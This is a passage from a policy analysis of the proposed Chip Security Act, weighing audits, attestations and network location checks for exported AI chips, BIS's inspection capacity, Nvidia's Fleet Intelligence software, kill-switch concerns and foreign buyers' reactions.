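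The calculation assumes that the inspector picks individual chips at random from the exporter's list. But chips come in servers of eight, and a smuggler would probably take whole servers. The site would then be missing 12 or 13 of its 1,250 servers. An inspector who picked 38 servers at random and checked every chip in them would check about 300 chips, but would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a gap. Picking 300 individual chips at random would bring the chance back to 95 percent, but the chips would be spread over about 270 servers, so the visit would take far longer.

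It also assumes that the inspector can tell when something is missing. If the owner has filled every empty place with a convincing replica, checking all 10,000 labels would find nothing. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that replicas stood in for thousands of servers. With that many replicas, testing whether even a small sample of the machines worked would probably have exposed the scheme.

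### Between visits

An audit shows what was at a site on one day. If audits are yearly, an owner could ship chips to China the day after one and have almost a year before the next. An owner with two sites could also move the same servers from one to the other ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day or by checking serial numbers they can trust.

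Advance notice makes the owner's task easier. BIS generally has to arrange its visits with the buyer or the foreign government, and some of them stall. Kurland (2024), testifying to the Senate for BIS, said the agency had put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List in 2023 because it could not schedule timely checks. The list names foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, and exporters face extra restrictions when selling to them. The threat of listing gives a buyer that wants more American goods a reason to let inspectors in, but it gives little reason to a shell company that already has its chips.

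### When a company vouches for its own chips

American companies, their subsidiaries and other firms that the Secretary of Commerce trusts could give attestations. The main condition is "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) applied this condition only to control and operation. The June 2026 text adds repair and disposal, which closes two ways for chips to leave a well-guarded building. A technician could report a working chip as broken and send it away, or a scrap dealer could resell retired chips.

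The repair clause is ambiguous. It covers repair "to the extent" that the American company or its subsidiaries do the work or directly supervise it. This could mean that they must supervise all repairs, or that they need not certify anything about repairs by outsiders. The second reading would leave out the repairs over which the company has the least control, so Commerce's rule would need to adopt the first reading or require separate records for chips sent to outside workshops.

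An American cloud company with its own data center abroad could meet these conditions with records it probably keeps anyway. Its staff install the servers, its software shows which machines are running, and its technicians log the serial number of each chip they replace. Customers use the chips only over the internet. The company would also risk losing business in the United States if it lied.

An independent reseller has no such records after the sale. If it sells 100 servers to a firm in Malaysia, it cannot know who enters the building or what happens to a broken chip. It could ask the buyer every year, but its attestation would only repeat what the buyer said.

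Harder cases fall between these two. An American cloud company may own its servers but rent space in a building whose local landlord employs the guards. Commerce would decide whether that is "sufficiently secure."

A truthful attestation would also identify who controls a server, which a location check cannot do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities in U.S. Semiconductors* points out that a server in Singapore could belong to Google, Microsoft or a Chinese shell company. A location check would give the same result for each. For diversion within a country, who controls the server matters more than where it is.

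But a company can sign a false attestation in good faith if its own staff deceive it. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. Two defendants, a co-founder and a general manager, allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Prosecutors also allege that the manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-center space. Super Micro maintains that the defendants deceived it. A brief from the think tank FDD, *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), treats the case as evidence that the industry cannot fully police itself. This applies most directly to firms that sell servers to others, since a cloud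 company that operates its own chips would notice if thousands stopped working.

### How BIS checks end use now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already inspects foreign buyers of many kinds of controlled goods, from machine tools to firearms. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Of these, 54 took place before a license decision and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. The total for fiscal 2021 was 1,030, according to *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

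Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. There were 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). At that staffing level, each would have done about 135 checks a year, with less than two working days for each check, including travel and paperwork. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for enough money for 65 and told members that enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

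| Period | BIS officers abroad | End-use checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 and 2023 | 11, plus one analyst | 2,988 over two years |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12 in June 2025 | 1,840 |
| July 2026 | 25 | no figure |
| Fiscal 2027 request | 65 | no figure |

Some end-use checks have been done by staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main work is promoting American exports. In a review of firearms exports, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had given these staff no guidance on the checks. GAO thought BIS could not be sure that they were qualified and impartial.

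BIS has also failed to finish checks it approved. In a second audit, also from 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had not added buyers to the watch list after bad results. BIS management learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because its computer system cannot send reminders.

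The Inspector General's Russia and Belarus audit found weak records as well. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting documents in the main database. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of them, but could not find even the officer's trip report for seven. Missing records would be a serious problem for chip audits, because an inspector who counts a site's chips in 2029 needs the serial numbers from the 2028 visit.

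The Inspector General stresses that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items. For China and Hong Kong, the share was about seven in every 100,000. BIS objected to this kind of comparison in the Russia and Belarus audit, because most American exports are goods such as crops that it does not control or has no reason to inspect. The objection is fair, and it is stronger for AI chips, since one visit to a large data center can cover thousands of them. BIS also argued that its checks work, because almost 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus had unfavorable results. But only 38 of those 132 results were signs of a violation, and officers could not complete the other 94 checks.

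### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

In its May 2026 estimate, the Congressional Budget Office assumed very little new inspection. It expected the bill to add work for 10 full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each per year, which accounts for the $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The new employees would finish the regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports, none of which involves visiting a data center. Kessler's budget request, which was not specifically for this bill, would add 370 positions to the 299 in BIS's enforcement unit.

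The estimate also includes almost no cost to companies. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, the office estimates the cost of mandates, the new duties that a bill imposes on private firms. But an exporter has no right to a license for advanced AI chips, so the office treats any new condition for getting or keeping one as part of the license, not as a mandate. If Commerce made a licensed exporter pay for yearly audits at 50 data centers, the estimate would not include that cost.

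The office identified one private mandate, which applies to firms that need no license but help to make, sell or transfer the chips. These firms would have to give Commerce information on request. The office expected them to have the information already, and expected the cost of providing it to fall below the law's threshold of $214 million a year. Because this estimate leaves out most of the cost of audits, it is not evidence that they would be cheap.

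### Offline sites

Some data centers have no internet connection, usually for security. If the bill accepted only network checks, their owners would have to connect them to the internet or give up buying American chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that allowing on-site audits solves this problem, and that companies, not the government, would have to prove where the chips are. If BIS also accepted attestations from established cloud companies, its few officers could spend their time on little-known buyers.

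The opposing argument is that the text does not limit these methods to offline sites. A connected data center in Malaysia could rely only on a yearly audit if Commerce agreed, and companies that dislike location software would have reason to ask for one. A smuggler could also take a site offline on purpose, so that missing replies would look normal and the only remaining check would be an occasional visit.

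Commerce could prevent most of this by writing a rule that makes owners explain why a site must be offline and requires unannounced visits in which randomly chosen chips have to sign a number on the spot. It could also combine methods, using a network check to detect chips that stop replying between visits and sending auditors to find out why. An attestation would be nearly as good as the network check for an American cloud company that runs its own buildings. But a yearly count of labels would be a poor substitute when a new firm has just bought thousands of chips, and BIS does not yet have the staff to do much more than that.

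## Whether the technology is ready

BIS has too few inspectors to count chips around the world. Much of the bill's practical value therefore depends on the network check, in which a landmark server times a chip's signed reply. The chip industry's main technical objection is that nobody has shown the check works outside a demonstration.

### The industry's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, came out against the bill on March 3, 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, said the group could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

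The term "on-chip" matches the bill as introduced in May 2025, which required companies to have each chip "outfitted with" location verification before export. That was still the official text when Neuffer spoke, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee did not approve its revised version until March 26. The revised version also accepted inspections, an existing method that is not built into the chip.

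In July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, according to Transformer, wrote to the committee's leaders to object. They argued that nobody had validated the technology at a global scale, tested it against people trying to defeat it, or established that it was reliable and secure. They said demonstrations in controlled settings did not reflect the difficulty of tracking tens of millions of chips and servers. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards, to lead a review before Congress required anything.

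The associations were also responding to the May 2025 text. They complained that it assumed every data center had a reliable internet connection, a fair criticism because that text accepted only location verification. A U.S. House draft dated six days before their letter had already added audits and company attestations, but they may not have seen it. They overstated their concern about chips already in circulation, since under either text a chip that stayed with the same owner abroad would not have needed a mechanism.

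The original bill text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025, already limited the requirement to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If no such technique had existed, Commerce would have faced a deadline with nothing it could lawfully require. Under the June 2026 text, it could use audits and attestations instead. The feasibility objection is therefore now an argument against one of the accepted methods rather than the whole bill.

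It is still a serious argument against that method. The bill is meant to deal with owners who want to cheat, and they may defeat a check that works well for owners who want to pass.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of what the bill would require. It announced the product in December 2025, later named it Fleet Intelligence, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. A customer installs a small program on each server. The program sends Nvidia readings such as power use, temperature, memory activity and errors, which the customer can see on a dashboard. Nvidia said that the service was opt-in, that the software could not change a chip's settings, and that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology.

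The product handles location in two ways, only one of which measures it. According to TechInformed's summary of a December 2025 Reuters report, the software could estimate which country a chip was in from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. At that point Nvidia had shown the feature privately to customers but had not released it.

The other way is a label, which customers set by sorting their machines into "compute zones", such as a data center, a state or a country. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a newly added machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone. According to *Usage*, Nvidia's technical page about the agent, the operator can also type in a zone when enrolling a machine, and later overwrite or delete it. An owner could therefore run a server in Shenzhen and label it "Johor".

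In *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Tom's Hardware inferred from the zones that the software could detect where the hardware was, but a zone that the owner typed in shows only where the owner claims the hardware is. If a neocloud (a company that specializes in renting out AI chips) gave BIS a report listing 5,000 chips in Johor, the agency would need to know whether the location came from timed replies or from the owner's label.

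Fleet Intelligence is better at verifying a chip's identity. According to Nvidia, the chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the results with a certificate stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares the results with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or when the customer requests it. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware, but it does not show where the chip is.

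Fleet Intelligence's signed check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can use the rest of the service. For an H200, the service can report temperature and workload, but it offers no signed proof that the readings came from that chip. This appears to be a limit of the product rather than the chips, since researchers have used an H100's signature in a location check.

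The customer also controls the agent. An operator can stop it, remove its credentials so that it sends nothing, or run it offline and save the readings to a file. The customer can choose how long Nvidia keeps the data, with a default of 365 days. These features are reasonable in a maintenance tool, but they would need to change before BIS could rely on the agent for enforcement. Commerce could, for example, set a minimum period for keeping records and treat an unexplained shutdown as a failed check.

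On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. It said the tool let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits and already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Bloomberg described the program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

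More than 100,000 chips are enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, far more than in a laboratory test but a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the global stock at the end of 2025 was equal to about 22 million H100s. Even if each enrolled chip had two or three times an H100's computing power, together they would make up only about 1 percent of that stock. Enrollment was also voluntary, so the figure shows that the software can run at scale for willing owners. It does not show how many of those chips Nvidia has located by timing.

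### Prototypes on the H100

The prototype on Nvidia's H100, which used rented Google servers as landmarks, is closer to the network check in the bill. Anyone can rent such servers, so a trial would probably not need a new worldwide network of machines.

The prototype is good evidence that a chip already on sale can take part in the check without new circuits. According to Transformer, some critics said the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, which would be a strong objection if the check required a redesign. IAPS, the think tank behind the best-known design for the check, estimated that a software version could take as little as six months to implement and that the firmware update would cost under $1 million. Both figures are forecasts, and no company has yet confirmed them by updating its chips worldwide.

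A successful prototype is also weak evidence of reliability. It can show that a chip can sign and return a message, but not how often 10,000 chips that are where they should be would miss the time limit because of poor connections, or what would happen after two years of firmware updates and repairs. The prototype also didn't test resistance to smugglers, because the researchers had no reason to cheat.

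### Google's own chips

The best evidence of use at scale may come from Google. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a May 2025 Reuters report in which two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, used similar technology to track its Tensor AI chips. It reportedly tracked them across all its data centers to protect against theft and other security breaches. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the account depends on unnamed sources.

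If Google's reported experience is accurate, tracking a very large number of AI chips is practical for a company that owns the chips, runs the buildings and controls the network. Google can place a timing server wherever it likes and send a technician when a chip stops replying. A chipmaker that has sold its products to an unfamiliar buyer in Malaysia can do neither without the buyer's help. Google's experience is therefore better evidence for checks by large cloud companies, which could probably use attestations anyway, than for checks on little-known buyers.

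According to the same Reuters report, independent technical experts agreed with Representative Bill Foster that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. At the time, Foster also wanted chips not to start without a proper license, which Tom's Hardware judged significantly harder than finding a chip's location. The June 2026 text does not require this feature, so doubts about whether companies could build it are not a reason to reject the network check.

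In June 2026, six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology backed the bill, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). They told congressional leaders that it would close important gaps in export controls and make American chip companies more competitive. Their support shows that the industry is not united, though these companies could profit from a tracking requirement.

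The table separates what each piece of evidence supports from what it leaves untested.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| H100 prototype | An existing chip can sign a timed reply | Reliability across many sites, and owners who cheat |
| Google's reported tracking | A company can track its own chips at scale | Chips that belong to someone else |
| Fleet Intelligence, more than 100,000 chips | Customers can run monitoring software at many sites | Owners who switch it off or enter a false location |

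None of these is a test of the network check on a worldwide fleet whose owners may be trying to defeat it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method "can be deployed at scale". That is a reasonable prediction for owners who cooperate, but the evidence does not yet show that the method would work at scale against smugglers.

### What Nvidia has said about feasibility

Foster gave a different picture of the industry's doubts in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026. He said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could build what the bill required. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" and said they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to comment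 or confirm his account.

The account is plausible, but it comes only from Foster, a sponsor of the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia's representatives were working with him on technical questions, so they were probably in a position to know. It is less clear what they meant by "this". An engineer could truthfully say that Nvidia can make a chip answer a timed message and still doubt that the answers would catch a determined smuggler. Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

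MIT Technology Review thought the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. However, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that its new software could indicate which country a chip was in. Foster's account adds little to these statements on whether Nvidia can write the software, but it matters because it appears to contradict the trade association's phrase "potentially infeasible".

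The two positions can both be true. Nvidia might be able to do something that would be difficult for another member, and a check that is easy to program might be hard to operate in every country. But the association's statement made neither distinction, and Nvidia has not said publicly which parts of the bill it considers infeasible. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly but sent a statement that diversion was insignificant.

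Jensen Huang's Senate testimony on December 3 was also general and did not establish how well a location check would work. He said Nvidia was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mollman. He also told senators he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Nvidia's decision three days earlier to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence of what it thinks is practical, because the company will have to make the tool work for paying customers.

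### Is global validation a fair condition?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can meet the trade associations' condition, because companies cannot validate a system at global scale without deploying it globally. Opponents can therefore block deployment and then cite the lack of it as proof that the system does not work. Chipmakers are also in the best position to run the test, because they control the firmware.

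The reply is right about the most literal version of the demand, because regulators rarely have worldwide data on a requirement before it takes effect. The bill's sponsors also conceded, in a March 2026 letter on a U.S. Senate website, that "no tool is foolproof". The fair comparison is with current practice, in which the seller often loses track of a chip once it is delivered.

But the associations also asked for tests in real-world conditions, and companies can meet that requirement. A trial at a limited number of data centers could measure how often honest owners fail the check and how easily a skilled team can fool it. The supporters do not explain in their reply why Commerce should skip such a trial. The fund calls further study a "delay tactic", which is unconvincing when nobody has published either measurement.

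### What a staged trial would show

A first stage with willing owners could measure how often honest data centers fail the check. That rate would determine whether BIS could handle the results. Suppose the network check covered 2,000 data centers abroad. If 2 percent of honest sites kept failing, BIS would have 40 to investigate, or fewer than two for each of the 25 enforcement officials it had overseas in July 2026. If 20 percent kept failing, it would have 400, which is more than a fifth of the end-use checks it carried out for all products in fiscal 2025.

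The number of sites in the trial would matter more than the number of chips. Chips in the same building usually share a connection, so if one fails because of a slow route, the others probably will too. A trial with 10,000 chips in 10 buildings would therefore test only about 10 connections. If *n* randomly chosen sites all pass, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

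**highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Sites tested, all passing | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

BIS could not tell from ten perfect results whether to expect 40 false alarms or 400, but it could from 100. The test sites should include both well-connected cities such as Singapore and places with indirect cable routes, or the result would be too optimistic.

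In a second stage, Commerce could hire specialists to act as smugglers. With permission, they might move some servers from Singapore to Japan without telling the people who run the check, then try to make the chips appear to still be in Singapore. They could forward messages to another computer, enter false labels, switch off the agent or try to extract a secret key. The trial would record how many of the moved chips still passed and how long it took to detect that the others had moved.

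A good result would show that the check resists the methods the team tried, but it would not give a reliable failure rate for future attacks, because smugglers can copy whatever works. One practical way to extract keys could defeat the check for thousands of chips, even if every attempt by the team had failed.

Unwilling buyers' behavior is the hardest thing to test. Smugglers would not volunteer for a trial, so a voluntary one would mostly measure honest companies. Supporters are right that some deployment has to come before there is evidence on unwilling buyers, but it does not have to be global. The Commerce Department could make the network check compulsory for new buyers in a few countries and compare their results with those of established companies.

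*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS began requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. BIS could approve some of these sales on condition that the buyer accepts a location check. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new rules were adding a layer of compliance for honest customers and "vilifying an entire region".

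A trial would not have to delay the bill. The sponsors' March letter asked for some of the bill's provisions to begin before Congress passed it. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and a trial began in February, Commerce would have more than five months of results before its report was due on July 30.

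## Backdoors, foreign customers and competition

Nvidia, trade groups and some policy analysts have objected that location checks could make chips easier to attack or drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. These objections would apply even if the checks worked well.

### Nvidia's statement against kill switches

The best-known version of the security objection is NVIDIA's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses the owner's control. NVIDIA wrote that some policymakers wanted hardware controls that could disable a GPU remotely, without the user's knowledge or consent. It called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

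Nvidia argues that secure systems use several independent safeguards so that no single failure can disable the whole system. Anyone who gained control of a kill switch could shut down every chip that responded to it. Nvidia's statement lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its GPUs. Most of those examples fall outside the Chip Security Act, which covers only data-center products.

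The statement also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to hold copies of the chip's keys so it could decrypt users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government dropped the program after a public backlash.

Nvidia objected to hardware controls but not to monitoring through "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as those that let owners find or erase a lost phone. It compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

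The statement does not name the Chip Security Act, and a House draft from the previous month said the bill did not require kill switches. But Nvidia had some reason to worry, because the official text at the time still required Commerce to study ways to change how an illegally acquired chip worked.

### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

In a timed location check, the chip signs a random number from the landmark server, and the number cannot make the chip do anything else. If the reply is late or never comes, the chip keeps running. ASF and GeoComply compare the check to temperature monitoring, which runs alongside the chip's work without affecting it.

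A kill switch requires more than a location check, because an outside party must be able to stop the chip. The chip could shut down when it receives a valid order, or it could need regular permission to keep running. The second design adds a risk for honest owners, since a long network outage could shut down their data centers.

| Feature | What the chip or its server does | What an attacker who took over the controlling server could gain |
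|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Signs a number and returns it | False location results, and knowledge of where chips are |
| Monitoring software | Reports power use, temperature and errors | Clues to when and how heavily the owner uses the chips |
| Remote shutdown order | Stops when it receives a valid order | The power to shut down chips |
| Expiring permission | Stops unless someone renews its permission | The power to shut down chips by withholding renewals |

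The Clipper comparison is weak on technical grounds. Clipper required the government to store secret keys, and anyone who stole them could have read private messages. A landmark server needs only the chips' public keys, which are not secret. ASF and GeoComply add that Clipper needed new hardware and was designed to give access to communications, while a location check can run as software and cannot reveal what a chip is computing.

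A reporting program still carries some risk. CSIS relays critics' concern that "calling home" gives attackers a new way in. If thousands of servers ran the same program, one flaw could expose them all, and the danger would be greater if the program had administrator rights. A central list of the world's AI chips would also be valuable to attackers.

ASF and GeoComply reply that the check would add no new hardware weaknesses because it would use security features Nvidia already sells and cloud companies already rely on. The hardware point is fair, but new software can have its own flaws. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping the program small, letting customers inspect its code and preventing it from changing a chip's settings.

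Firmware updates connect reporting a chip's location and disabling the chip more closely than supporters usually admit. If Nvidia can send a chip new firmware, it could in principle send firmware that stops the chip from working. The location check would not create that power, but a rule requiring owners to keep their location software up to date could limit their freedom to refuse updates.

ASF and GeoComply quote Nvidia's statement in support of location checks, but they leave out the word "optional". Under a Commerce rule, an owner who switched off the software could fail the check, so the bill would not fully meet the standard Nvidia set in August 2025. Nvidia has since moved away from that standard by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for its specialist cloud customers abroad, so it is now hard for the company to argue that compulsory reporting is dangerous in itself.

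### Whether the bill rules out a kill switch

ASF and GeoComply write that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the June 2026 text says only that the bill does not *direct* the Secretary of Commerce to require them.

The difference matters most for later improvements, which the bill calls enhancements. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, Commerce would have to study tamper protection and any other suitable method of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A feature that disabled a stolen chip would fit that description. The bill allows the Secretary to require enhancements but does not direct the Secretary to do so, so a future Secretary could argue that this power extends to kill switches. Chip companies could reply that Congress clearly meant to exclude kill switches, but they would have little chance to argue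 this in court because the bill limits judicial review.

The bill contains some protection. Commerce's study of enhancements would have to cover their effect on performance, the new vulnerabilities they might introduce and the cost of defeating them. The Secretary would also have to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but only for enhancements. For the first mechanism, Commerce would have to consult security and privacy specialists and use their feedback to follow best practices.

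Nvidia's objection is therefore strong against a kill switch and much weaker against a timed location check.

### China's summons over the H20

Some customers may avoid American chips because they fear a kill switch, whether or not one exists. In the best-documented reaction of this kind, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. The United States had let Nvidia resume sales of the chip to China about two weeks earlier.

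According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. It also pointed to American lawmakers' call for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and that Nvidia risked a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The American memory chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using its products.

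In August 2025, people familiar with the matter told reporters that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of Nvidia's H20 chip. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), the guidance was strongest for government and national security work.

The regulator's published statement relied on American proposals and experts' remarks, not on a test that had found a backdoor. Beijing also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to put pressure on Nvidia. The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips* quotes Tilly Zhang, an analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, as saying that Nvidia's chips had become "dispensable for China" and were easy to put on the negotiating table. Still, Nvidia faced commercial trouble over a tracking requirement that was only a proposal.

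The June 2026 text could make the conflict with China more direct. It covers chips exported to any foreign country, so the H200s that Nvidia may lawfully sell to Chinese companies would need a security mechanism too. A network check would resemble what the Chinese regulator objected to. Audits would need Chinese cooperation, which BIS has struggled to get, and attestations may require an American company to control the chips. If Beijing refused all three, Nvidia could lose its legal sales in China. Some of the bill's supporters might welcome that, but it would undercut the administration's decision to allow H200 sales to China.

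### Beijing's reaction to the chip bills

The Chinese embassy in Washington objected when senators moved to add the three chip bills to the defense bill in July 2026. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, acknowledged that the defense bill was a domestic matter but opposed inserting "negative content about China", according to Chow. Liu said that arbitrarily disrupting supply chains served no one's interest and told the United States to stop "politicising" trade and technology. In the quoted remarks, Liu was responding to all three bills and did not mention backdoors or tracking.

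China reacted similarly that November, when BIS issued a rule on chip licenses and remote access to chips. The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing objects this strongly even to ordinary licensing rules, so Congress would probably gain little goodwill there by dropping location checks.

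### Buyers outside China

CSIS warns that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for chips with fewer American conditions. It compares this to decisions by Spain, Portugal and Switzerland to reconsider buying the F-35 fighter jet. Their reasons included American control through the plane's software, rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy, so the example does not show how much the software mattered. CSIS names no customer that has rejected an American AI chip because of location checks.

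The public evidence from Southeast Asia is mostly about licensing. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government responded to the November rule by calling the country a "trusted international business hub". The government said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was going over the details with US officials. A government that wants to protect this reputation might even welcome proof that chips are still where they should be.

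Singapore's reaction is a poor guide to what large buyers in the Gulf or Europe would do. Nvidia's new requirement should provide better evidence. If foreign cloud companies cancel orders because of Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia will know well before any Commerce rule takes effect.

Buyers also have to consider how much the US government would learn about them. The June 2026 text of the bill would let Commerce keep its own record of every exported chip's location and user. ASF and GeoComply say the bill does not permit government surveillance, because companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but that does not describe the June 2026 text well.

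ASF and GeoComply are right that the bill doesn't require a live feed to the government. They also point out that chip operators already monitor power use, which could reveal when a company is training an AI model. A location check would reveal much less about the owner's work. But a data-center company in Riyadh that keeps its size or its tenants secret could reasonably object to appearing in an American register.

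The bill might also lead to checks on how customers use their chips. Commerce's first study would have to identify ways to verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed". Access could include remote use, although the requirement that follows the study mentions only diversion.

BIS has already started to regulate remote use by other means. Its November rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters will therefore have to ask some foreign data centers about their customers even if the Chip Security Act does not become law.

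### Conflicts with data-localization laws

Data-localization laws require companies to keep certain data in the country where they collected it. A timed location check could comply fairly easily, because it produces only a random number, a signature and a travel time. A landmark server in the same country could store these and send only a pass or fail result abroad.

Other records would be harder to handle, because monitoring software sends detailed readings to its maker and an audit report might contain the names of staff and tenants as well as serial numbers. China's regulator based its summons of Nvidia on laws covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so it could object to such transfers on several grounds.

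The June text directs Commerce to provide "flexibility" where these laws require a new approach, but it does not specify what should happen if a country forbids a company to send even a pass-or-fail result. Commerce could accept an audit instead, or refuse to license exports to that country. If it simply excused owners from the check, smugglers would have a reason to set up front companies there.

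### Whether buyers could switch to Chinese chips

According to ASF and GeoComply, the Information Technology Industry Council argued that tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive", and the Software & Information Industry Association had similar concerns. The direct cost is unlikely to be decisive, since the estimates for new firmware and a network of landmark servers total less than $14 million in the first year. CSIS says that chipmakers worry more about how customers will see the technology than about its cost.

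All American chipmakers would face the same rule, so Nvidia would not lose customers to AMD because of it. The objection that the rule would drive customers away therefore depends on whether they could get good enough chips from companies outside the United States.

In 2025 Huawei could not have met most of China's demand for Nvidia's AI chips, according to figures from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year and Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 at 1.8 million, so Huawei could have met about a ninth of that demand, ignoring differences in the chips' power. The fund also says that Huawei's founder admitted its chips were a generation behind, and that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on them. The fund is campaigning for the Chip Security Act, and Huawei has had more than a year to improve its chips and make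 more of them.

More recently, companies sought US licenses to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. That figure may overstate demand, because applicants can ask for more than they expect to buy, but ByteDance and Tencent did take H200s in August despite Beijing's import restrictions. If large Chinese companies still want American chips even as their government steers them toward domestic ones, a data center in Malaysia is unlikely to give up Nvidia just to avoid a location check. Chinese chipmakers with unmet demand at home would also have few chips to export.

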